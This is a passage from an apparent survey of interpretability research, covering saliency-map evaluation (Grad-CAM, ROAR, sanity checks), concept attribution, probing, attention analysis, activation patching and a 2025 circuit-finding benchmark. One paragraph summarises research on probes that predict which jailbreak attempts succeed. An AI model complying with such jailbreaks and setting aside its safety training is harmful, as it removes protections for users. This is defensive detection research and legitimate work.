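αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, and Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ).

A made-up network with two feature maps, each two cells by two, shows the arithmetic for the label "cat".

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, activations | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Map 1, gradients (average 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
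| Map 2, activations | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Map 2, gradients (average −1) | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM, positive part | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Map 1 might detect cat faces and map 2 dog faces. The heat map lights up on the left, most strongly at the top. The right side has negative values because a dog's face there lowers the score for "cat". The last step removes these values so that the heat map shows only evidence for "cat".

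Grad-CAM's maps are blurry because the grid in a late layer is much coarser than the image. Selvaraju and colleagues sharpened them by multiplying them, pixel by pixel, with the output of Guided Backpropagation, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. They tested it on people recruited online. In one test, participants saw a map made for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph and had to say which. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation alone, which is no better than guessing between two options. In another test, participants compared maps from two networks that had made the same correct prediction and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The more accurate network scored +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

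These results concern what people can learn from a saliency map. There was less evidence on whether the maps match what the network does. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of the image, measured how the network's score changed, and compared those changes with the maps. The two agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.17 for Guided Backpropagation.

Grad-CAM was appealing partly because it works on many kinds of networks, needing only gradients and a convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures, using a photograph of a red fire hydrant with a yellow top. The map of evidence for the answer "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" covered the cap.

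### Removing the important pixels and training again

By 2018 researchers had more than a dozen methods for scoring pixels by importance but hadn't agreed on how to choose among them. Judging by their titles, four of the eight attribution papers at WHI 2018 examine existing methods. Two of those four present tests that became widely cited. Been Kim, one of the workshop's three editors, was an author of the test described here.

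In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a test of saliency maps called RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. It deletes the pixels a map marks as important from every training and test image, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network still does well, the deleted pixels cannot have been essential to the task. The network is retrained because simply deleting the pixels and measuring how far the original network's accuracy falls can be misleading. A photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the original training data, so accuracy may fall sharply even if the deleted pixels carried no information.

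Hooker and colleagues showed the effect of retraining on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were a good one. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

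The main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on three photograph datasets. The published version of the study, from NeurIPS 2019, covers 18 scoring methods. For each method and dataset, Hooker and colleagues replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour and trained five networks at each level.

| Dataset | Training images | Accuracy on undamaged images |
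|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 1,281,167 | 76.68% |
| Food 101 (dishes) | 75,750 | 84.54% |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 47,386 | 66.65% |

In the control condition, which removed pixels at random, a retrained network still classified 63.53% of ImageNet photographs correctly with 90% of the pixels gone. The original network, tested on the same kind of damaged images without retraining, classified about 0.5% correctly. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy that earlier tests would have attributed to a saliency map came from testing the network on images unlike those it was trained on.

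A good saliency map should lower accuracy more than random removal does. Most of those tested did not.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Compared with random removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the output | Worse |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient with negative signals blocked | Worse |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradient averaged along a path from a black image | Worse |
| SmoothGrad | Average score over 15 noisy copies of the image | Worse |
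| SmoothGrad-Squared | Average squared score over the noisy copies | Far better |
| VarGrad | Variance of the score over the noisy copies | Far better |

The first three methods did worse than random removal on all three datasets and at every level of removal, with the widest gap at 90%. They also did no better than a Sobel filter, a fixed edge-detection formula that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad takes 15 times as much computation as a single map, yet it did worse than a single map for two of the three base methods. Squaring the scores without averaging them made the results slightly better than random removal. Squaring makes strongly negative pixels count as important, but this alone did not explain the large gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and Hooker and colleagues did not determine why they occurred.

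The test itself may be part of the answer. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information, so a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but it can't do this when one solid region is removed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a direct check on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own method, but the scores were similar once the researchers blurred their method's maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), later a paper at ICML's 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop, reports the same bias towards blurry maps.

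*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises a different objection, that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Removing the pixels highlighted by a perfect map of a bird would leave a bird-shaped hole. The retrained network could learn to recognise the hole, and the map would then score worse on the test.

These objections cast more doubt on the ranking of methods than on the finding that some of them failed. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation also did badly in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues had not tested, was among the best methods both in those experiments and in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). Its blurriness may explain some of that success. These results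 give reason to prefer Grad-CAM to raw gradients, but little reason to trust its fine detail.

### Explanations that change when the image hardly does

At the same workshop, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, asked whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. They measured the worst case near each input. Writing e(x) for the list of scores that explains input x, they searched for the nearby input x′ that maximises

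‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers and x′ lies within 0.1 of x. If moving the input by 0.05 moves the scores by 0.5, the ratio is 10. No particular value counts as a pass, so the measure serves only to compare methods.

They tested seven methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients. When they added slight noise to an image of a handwritten digit, the network's confidence barely changed, but several explanations changed noticeably. LIME's changed dramatically, as did those from a method that covers up patches of the image. LIME divides an image into patches and includes only a few in its explanation, so a small change to the image can replace one patch with another. Methods that query the model on altered inputs were generally less stable than those based on gradients.

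Gradient saliency could fail too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola changed a photograph of a bull mastiff in a way that a person could hardly see. The network's confidence moved only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map looked quite different. The search for such changes was too slow to run on many large photographs, so they ran it on only a few and did not show how common these cases are.

How stable explanations should be is debatable. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations when the model was linear and unstable ones only when it was a neural network, so an unstable explanation may accurately reflect an unstable model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this point themselves and answered that the need for stability depends on the explanation's purpose. An engineer looking for a bug needs to see every influence on the output, including accidental ones, while someone trying to learn about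 the subject matter, such as which symptoms go with a disease, needs the influences that hold across similar cases.

Defenders of these methods could also cite a proof in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021). It shows that, for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the ratio above can never exceed G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the amount of noise added to the copies. More noise therefore gives a stronger guarantee of stability. But stability is useful only in a method that has also passed some test of accuracy, because a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable and useless. SmoothGrad, which the proof covers, is one of the methods that lost to random removal.

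### Sanity checks and the replies to them

The best-known criticism of saliency maps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, appeared outside these workshops, at the main NeurIPS conference in 2018. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that explained that learning should change substantially. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lower layers.

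Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which no longer matched the images, and again some maps looked much like those from a properly trained network. They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector. People expect an explanation to highlight edges, so a viewer who sees the outline of a cat assumes that the network used it. This matters for the study with the dog and the cat, where Guided Grad-CAM had helped people. The method's coarse part does depend on what the network learned about the label, but the fine detail that made the pictures persuasive may have come largely from the photograph.

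Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already replied to an early workshop version of this work. They objected that the comparison ignored the sign of each pixel's score and included pixels whose score could not have changed. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by each pixel's difference from a black image, so a black pixel scores zero in any network, trained or random, and two maps of a dark photograph will agree over much of their area. After correcting both problems, they found no correlation between the maps from the trained and random networks.

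In 2021 Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld made a broader objection. If the object is the only striking thing in every picture, maps from very different networks will all highlight it, and they will look similar because of the choice of pictures. Yona and Greenfeld built simple tasks to avoid this problem, and some of the original conclusions no longer held on them. The replies make a strong case that Integrated Gradients failed this check unfairly. They do not apply to its poor results after retraining, which come from a different kind of experiment.

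The dispute lasted partly because nobody knows the right answer for a real network, so each test measures a substitute. Retraining measures information in the dataset, the robustness ratio measures stability, and randomisation measures dependence on the parameters. A method can do well on one test and badly on another, as SmoothGrad did. In a 2021 review of the field, Hase complained that researchers working on feature importance rarely specify whether they are studying one model, a family of models or the task itself, which makes their results hard to compare.

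### Concept attribution

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of an image influenced the network's prediction, not which features in those parts mattered. A bright patch on a zebra could reflect the stripes, the animal's shape or the grass behind it. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, ends by urging researchers to look beyond explanations of single predictions.

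Concept attribution was the main attempt to explain image networks through concepts that people understand. Its standard method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues published in 2018. TCAV measures, for example, how much "striped" matters to a network's score for "zebra".

The user first collects examples of the concept, perhaps a few dozen pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures. The network processes both sets, and the software records the activations at one layer. Each picture's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear classifier then learns to separate the striped points from the random ones. The concept direction v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. Moving a picture's activations along v makes them more like those of a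 striped thing.

The next step measures whether such a move would raise the score for "zebra". Let a(x) be the activations for a photograph x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score. The directional derivative is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

the rate at which the score changes when the activations move a little way along v. With only two activations, a gradient of (3, −1) and a concept direction of (0.6, 0.8), it is 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. The result is positive, so more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score for this photograph. For another photograph with a gradient of (1, −2) it is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, and more stripedness would lower the score.

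The TCAV score is the share of examples of the class for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive derivative, the score is 0.8. The score describes how the network treats zebras in general, whereas a saliency map covers a single picture. The method also works on a network that someone else has already trained, and it doesn't require concept labels in the training data.

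A linear classifier will find some direction between any two sets of pictures, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with many random sets, and accepted a concept only if its scores differed reliably from the random sets' scores. Other weaknesses are harder to remove. The score counts a barely positive derivative the same as a large one, so it measures how consistently a concept matters, not how strongly. The direction also depends on the example pictures. If most of the striped things in them are black and white, v may partly represent colour. Finally, the method tests only the concepts people choose, so it can miss a shortcut that nobody suspected.

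None of the 73 papers on the three lists, or the 33 on the earlier WHI lists, has concept attribution as its main method. This is surprising because Kim, who was interested in concept work, helped to organise the NIPS 2016 workshop and edit the WHI 2018 proceedings. Concept work seems to have gone straight to larger venues. TCAV appeared at the main ICML conference in 2018, in the same week and city as WHI. The zeros in the table are therefore not evidence of a lack of interest in concept attribution, which was one of the field's more influential ideas.

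*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which also appeared at the main ICML conference, took a related approach and built the concepts into the network. The model first predicts a set of named concepts from the image, such as "bone spurs" in a knee x-ray, and then predicts the final grade from those concepts alone. Its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks on x-rays and bird photographs. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly reported bone spurs can correct that value, and the model's grade changes accordingly. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy considerably. Unlike TCAV, the method requires someone to label every concept in the training images.

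Researchers soon raised doubts about concept bottleneck models similar to those about saliency maps. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper at ICLR, another large conference, reported that the models fell short of the goals set for them, which were to be interpretable, predictable and open to correction. A network can correctly predict "bone spurs" from something else in the x-ray that tends to accompany them, and a doctor could not tell this from the list of concepts.

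## Language models at BlackboxNLP, 2018–2025

Nearly half of the archival papers at the first BlackboxNLP, in November 2018, studied recurrent networks, and only two studied transformers. In 2025 all but one studied transformer language models. The methods changed later than the models. Most of the 2021 papers already studied transformers, but only one paper that year used intervention in a network's internals as its main method. By 2024 about a quarter of the papers did.

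The table covers the archival papers of four editions. *Proceedings of the 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (edited by Linzen, Chrupała and Alishahi, 2018) contains 33 papers. *Proceedings of the Fourth BlackboxNLP Workshop on Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks* (edited by Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues, 2021) contains 43, and *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (edited by Belinkov, Kim and colleagues, 2024) contains 35. The last column covers the 28 full papers in the 2025 volume, edited by Belinkov and colleagues.

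| | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Method family** | | | | |
| Interpretable by design | 6 of 33 | 4 of 43 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 28 |
| Input attribution or surrogate | 6 of 33 | 5 of 43 | 4 of 35 | 3 of 28 |
| Concept attribution | 0 of 33 | 0 of 43 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 28 |
| Probing | 6 of 33 | 10 of 43 | 6 of 35 | 4 of 28 |
| Intervention on internals or circuit analysis | 0 of 33 | 1 of 43 | 9 of 35 | 8 of 28 |
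| Sparse autoencoder | 0 of 33 | 0 of 43 | 2 of 35 | 2 of 28 |
| Other | 15 of 33 | 23 of 43 | 13 of 35 | 11 of 28 |
| **Model type** | | | | |
| Tabular, rule or tree model | 0 of 33 | 1 of 43 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 28 |
| Image network | 0 of 33 | 0 of 43 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 28 |
| Recurrent network | 16 of 33 | 1 of 43 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 28 |
| Transformer language model | 2 of 33 | 33 of 43 | 29 of 35 | 27 of 28 |
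| Other or none | 15 of 33 | 8 of 43 | 5 of 35 | 1 of 28 |

Any transformer that works on text, including a translation system, counts here as a transformer language model. Speech models and models that combine images with text count as "other". The word "probing" in a title is not enough to place a paper in the probing family, because language researchers also use the word for checking how a model handles test sentences.

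Some of the labels are debatable. In 2025, for example, the intervention row includes a paper on fine-tuning attention heads and one on dimensions with unusually large activations. Removing those two would lower the count from 8 of 28 papers to 6 of 28, still far above the 2021 level. The 2025 volume also contains four papers from a competition on finding circuits, and adding them to the original count would raise it to 12 of 32.

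In every edition, most of the papers under "other" test models' behaviour. In 2018, Wilcox, Levy and colleagues gave recurrent networks sentences such as "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", where "what" stands in for the missing object of "devoured", and found that they could keep track of such gaps. The results of these tests depend heavily on the criterion for passing. Vázquez Martínez (2021) compared two criteria on pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not. The usual criterion only requires a model to prefer the acceptable sentence, and the best BERT model passed on 94% of the pairs. When the size of its preference also had to track how strongly people preferred one sentence, it passed on 38%. The pass rate of a simple model based on three-word sequences fell from 75% to 30%.

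The organisers' interests had shifted too, even at this unusually stable workshop. *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability first among its topics, with probing and saliency further down. The organisers accepted 28 full papers, 26 extended abstracts and 3 competition papers from 99 submissions. Roughly half of the extended abstracts have titles about model internals. The extended abstracts also cover more kinds of model than the full papers, including an image generator and Mamba, a newer alternative to the transformer.

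### From recurrent networks to BERT and then GPT

Google researchers posted BERT online three weeks before the first workshop. BERT is a transformer trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides of each gap. GPT-style models, which OpenAI introduced the same year, are transformers that predict the next token from the preceding text alone.

Both transformer papers in 2018 were about translation. In one, Raganato and Tiedemann found that every layer of the network that reads the source sentence contained syntactic information, and that meaning was easier to recover from the higher layers. By 2021, transformer papers typically studied BERT. Of the 33 that year, 17 mention BERT or a close relative in the abstract, eight have "BERT" in the title, and two mention GPT-2 in the abstract.

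None of the 2024 titles name BERT or a close relative, and only three of the abstracts do. Twelve of the 35 titles contain "LLM" or "large language model", while no 2021 title contains either term. Workshop papers therefore moved from recurrent networks to BERT between 2018 and 2021, and to GPT-style models between 2021 and 2024. A study of BERT at the 2019 workshop, described below, shows that the first change had begun within a year.

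Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that newer large language models, even after further training on the task, predicted Chinese classifiers less accurately than the older BERT. A classifier is a small word that goes between a number and a noun and depends on the type of object. BERT can use the noun that follows to predict the classifier, while a GPT-style model has to predict the classifier before reaching the noun.

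### How probing works

Probing was the most distinctive method of the early editions. The best-paper award in 2018 went to Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, who asked how a recurrent language model keeps track of whether a subject is singular or plural. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the model has to remember "keys" while it reads "cabinet". Their study can serve as an example of the procedure:

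1. Take a trained model and freeze its parameters.
2. Choose a property and label some sentences with it, here "singular subject" or "plural subject".
3. Run the sentences through the model and record the activations h at one layer and one position.
4. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from h alone.
5. Test the probe on new sentences, then repeat for other layers and positions to see where the information is.

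The simplest probe is linear. It computes

p(plural) = σ(w · h + b),

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With two invented activations h = (2, −1), weights (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. The probe would answer "plural".

Giulianelli and colleagues followed the number information word by word and found where it became corrupted in sentences that the model got wrong. When the probe gave the wrong answer, they shifted the model's state in the direction that would correct the probe's answer, and the model then chose the right verb form much more often. The paper counts under probing because of its title and main method, but it also intervenes on the model's internals, several years before such work became common at the workshop.

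The technique had no settled name at first. Alishahi and colleagues list "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier", "probing" and "decoding" as names for the same idea. It also appeared outside language workshops, in a NIPS 2016 paper on tweets by Ganesh, Gupta and Varma. They compared representations from simple word counts and topic models with those from neural networks, to learn what a representation contained before anyone used it for a harder task such as judging sentiment.

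A linear probe can only find information stored along a direction in the space of activations. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens and found that the smallest networks stored each position's token at a different order of magnitude rather than in a different direction. A linear probe could miss information that such a network constantly uses.

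### Is the probe learning the task itself?

When a probe's accuracy is high, the model may have organised its activations around the property, or the probe may have learned to infer the property from something simpler. The second possibility came up at the first workshop. Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed recurrent networks for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and included an untrained network with random parameters. The probe still did quite well on it. They attributed this to the random network's state preserving the identity of nearby words, since a probe that can identify the word "the" needs only to memorise that "the" is a determiner.

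Hewitt and Liang proposed a remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), at the main EMNLP conference. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed. "Cat" might always have tag 7 and "ran" always tag 31, whatever the sentence. The model cannot have learned these tags, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after its training. A probe can therefore do well on this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined

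selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, using 45 part-of-speech tags. Each cell is a percentage, except in the last column, which shows percentage points.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
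| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Small neural network, ELMo layer 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On layer 1 the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network also learns 92.8% of the meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy but lower selectivity, which suggests that it may make individual words easier to identify, and so easier to memorise, rather than represent parts of speech better.

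Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in 2020 that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, rather than a deliberately weak one, because a weak probe underestimates how much information a representation holds. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of probing. A network cannot add information about a sentence that the sentence lacked, so a powerful enough probe could recover the grammar from the raw words. Measuring how much information is present is therefore not very interesting. Researchers who want to measure how easily a simple probe can extract the information have to limit the probe's power or penalize it in some way.

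One way to account for it is to measure the number of bits needed to describe the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs many examples to learn the task gets a worse score, even if it eventually becomes accurate. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) used this measure on two relatives of BERT. ELECTRA held most of its linguistic information in deeper layers and XLNet in earlier ones, so conclusions about BERT did not necessarily apply to similar models. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) still measured accuracy, but trained probes on easy examples and tested them on harder ones, where shallow clues are less likely to work.

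None of these remedies shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 versions of a document-search model from different random starting points. They could extract gender and occupation more easily from its representations than from those of the language model it was built on. But ease of extraction was mostly a poor guide to search performance, and the gender information did not cause the model's gender bias.

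A probe used only to give a warning needs the information to be present in the model, whether or not the model uses it. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to estimate, before a language model answered, whether it was likely to make something up. The probe was right 84% of the time on average. Such probes must also work on new cases, which can be difficult. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training, using 35 attack methods. Their probes predicted well which attempts would succeed when the kind of attack was familiar, but did not transfer well between families of attacks. The researchers then shifted the models' activations along the directions the probes had found, which changed how often the models complied. By 2025, probing papers often included such a causal test.

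### Reading attention weights

Transformers gave researchers a second thing to read. For each position i in a text, an attention head computes a weight for every position j,

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ),

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of numbers that the head computes from the activations at the two positions, leaving out a fixed scaling factor. The weights for each i are positive and add up to 1. They determine how much position i draws from each of the others. They resemble a saliency map that the model produces for itself, at no extra cost.

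*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), by Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, examined all 144 heads of the smaller BERT model, 12 in each of 12 layers. Using sentences whose grammar had been marked by linguists, they checked whether each head gave the highest weight to the word grammatically linked to the current word. They compared the heads with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word, using the best distance for each grammatical relation.

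| Relation | Example | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner of a noun | "the" and "talks" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object of a verb | "funds" and "buying" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary | "was" and "sold" | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Possessive | "its" and "plan" | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Object of a preposition | "table" and "on" | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| All relations together | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

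Some of BERT's attention heads specialised in a single grammatical relation, although nobody had trained BERT on grammar. No head did well on grammar as a whole. Another head linked pronouns and other mentions to an earlier mention of the same thing with 65% accuracy, compared with 27% for picking the nearest earlier mention and 69% for an older system built from hand-written rules. Choosing the best of 144 heads after seeing the results inflates the heads' scores somewhat, but is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 points.

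Clark and colleagues also found that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention went to a marker that separates two passages. Changing those weights had little effect on the model's output. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when its specialised function is not needed, so a large weight can mean that the head is doing nothing.

Researchers also disagreed that year about whether attention weights explain predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers built mostly on recurrent networks. They found that attention weights agreed only weakly with gradient-based scores, and that they could often substitute very different weights without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that altering the weights for one input at a time, with the rest of the model fixed,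 proves little, because the model learned its attention weights and its other parameters together. They found it harder to train whole models that behaved the same with different attention. On some tasks, they also found that a model with uniform attention did just as well, so the learned weights could not have been an important part of any explanation for those tasks.

Stevens and Su (2021) later reported that, on a dataset of edited sentences, attention in BERT-style models matched people's reasons for the edits better than gradient saliency did. This supports attention as an explanation of the models' decisions less than it appears to, because, as Alishahi and colleagues had warned after the first workshop, an explanation can seem reasonable to a person without being what caused the model's decision. Finding the cause requires changing something inside the model.

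### Activation patching

Activation patching does this with a pair of inputs. Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024) used the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and the same question about France. The researcher runs the model on the France prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Italy prompt, replaces the activation at a chosen layer and position with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation at that layer and position carried information about the country that later layers still used.

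To measure partial effects, let m be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Write x for the Italy prompt, x′ for the France prompt, and m(x; a ← a′) for the margin on x after patching in the activation a′ from x′. The effect is

[m(x; a ← a′) − m(x)] / [m(x′) − m(x)].

It is 0 if patching changes nothing and 1 if it has the full effect of changing the prompt. The margins below are invented.

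| Run | Margin for "Paris" over "Rome" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Italy prompt, unchanged | −4 | 0 |
| France prompt, unchanged | 6 | 1 |
| Italy prompt, patched at the country's name in an early layer | 5 | (5 + 4)/10 = 0.9 |
| Italy prompt, patched at the same word in a late layer | −3.8 | (−3.8 + 4)/10 = 0.02 |

Ben Artzy and Schwartz found the same pattern in real models. The model still answered "Rome" when they made the swap in the top third of the layers, but answered "Paris" when they made it earlier. In a related test on four models and four tasks, they replaced the activations of all earlier tokens with random numbers. Performance often hardly fell if the replacement began in the last 30–50% of the layers, but could drop to chance if it began earlier. They concluded that a model gathers information from previous tokens in its first layers, then processes it mostly within each token's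 position. A probe could not have shown this, because information about Italy may still be readable at a position that no later layer uses.

The choice of pair affects what researchers can conclude. The two prompts above differ only in the country, so an effect must concern the country. If the second prompt had asked for the largest city in France, the prompts would have differed in two ways, and researchers could not have told which difference caused an effect. Patching compares only two inputs at a time, so researchers repeat it over many pairs.

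Two papers from 2020 introduced the method to language research, one of them at BlackboxNLP. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues presented the other, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, at the main NeurIPS conference. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They then replaced "nurse" with "man", recorded one component's activation, and inserted it into the run on the original sentence. The resulting change in the probabilities is the component's indirect effect, a term from statistics for an influence that passes through an intermediate step. They found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the bias.

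Geiger, Richardson and Potts presented the other paper, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, at BlackboxNLP itself. They started from an explicit theory of how a model might reason. "She saw an elm" implies "she saw a tree", but adding "not" reverses the direction, so a logical reasoner would first work out how "elm" relates to "tree" and then check for negation. If a BERT model stores the first result in some activation, swapping that activation between two examples should change the model's answer as the theory predicts. This happened for some groups of examples, hence "partially" in the title. Geiger and colleagues called this kind of swap an interchange intervention. It differs from ordinary patching because the theory predicts an answer for every swap.

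By 2024 interventions had become routine at the workshop. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a single direction in the activations of several models that tracked sentiment from negative to positive. Removing it lowered accuracy on film reviews from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so the model had stored part of a sentence's sentiment at the commas, which have none of their own.

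When researchers disable one component of a model, others may compensate, so a small change in output does not prove that the component is unimportant. This compensation is called self-repair. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a token's score when earlier layers have raised it too much by copying the token from the text. If a researcher disables the head that does the copying, this second head has nothing left to suppress, so the output changes less than expected. On one narrow task, suppression of copying accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

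Cost is a more practical problem. Testing every component by patching takes a separate run for each. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) instead used attribution patching, which estimates the effects from a gradient:

change in m ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a.

If an activation is 2 on one prompt and 5 on the other, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated change is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. EAP makes this estimate for every connection in the model using two forward passes and one backward pass. Averaged over the tasks tested, it was better than slower automatic methods at recovering circuits that other researchers had found by hand. Like gradient saliency, it can miss an effect where the function is flat. A later version, EAP-IG, addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

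### The 2025 competition on circuits and causal variables

Workshop researchers had many methods for finding circuits and needed a way to tell which ones worked, as image researchers had with saliency maps. The workshop's shared task, a competition on common data, used the two-track Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues presented at ICML 2025.

In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by importance for a task. The tasks include predicting which name should come next in a sentence, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The evaluation keeps only the top-ranked connections and patches all the others with activations from a contrasting input. It then computes the circuit's faithfulness,

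f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing kept)].

If the whole model has a margin of 5, the model with every connection patched has −1 and the circuit has 3.8, then f = 4.8/6 = 0.8. The evaluation computes f for circuits of many sizes, from a tiny fraction of the connections to all of them, and combines the results into two scores. The first is the area under the curve of f against size, where higher is better, and it rewards finding the connections that help performance. The second is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better, and it rewards matching the whole model, including its mistakes. A circuit with f = 1.2 outperforms the model it is meant to explain, which improves the first score and worsens the second.

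Three teams submitted eight methods in total to this track. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, who ran the competition, reported that combining several rankings and selecting connections more carefully brought notable gains over earlier methods.

| Team | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mondorf, Wang and colleagues | Combine the scores of several methods, or use EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for a slower, more precise search | Both helped; combining several methods, including the two-stage search, worked best |
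| Nikankin, Arad and colleagues | Keep connections whose scores stay consistent across resampled data, favour strongly positive scores, and choose the set by integer programming instead of one at a time | More faithful circuits on several tasks and models |
| Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues | Score whole paths from input to output instead of single connections | Among the top results on GPT-2 Small |

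Brunello and colleagues compared two ways of disabling a path, either removing its effect or replacing it with the effect from a contrasting input. Replacement worked better on GPT-2 Small, but the two methods did not differ significantly on the newer Qwen2.5, so the advantage may not extend beyond the older model.

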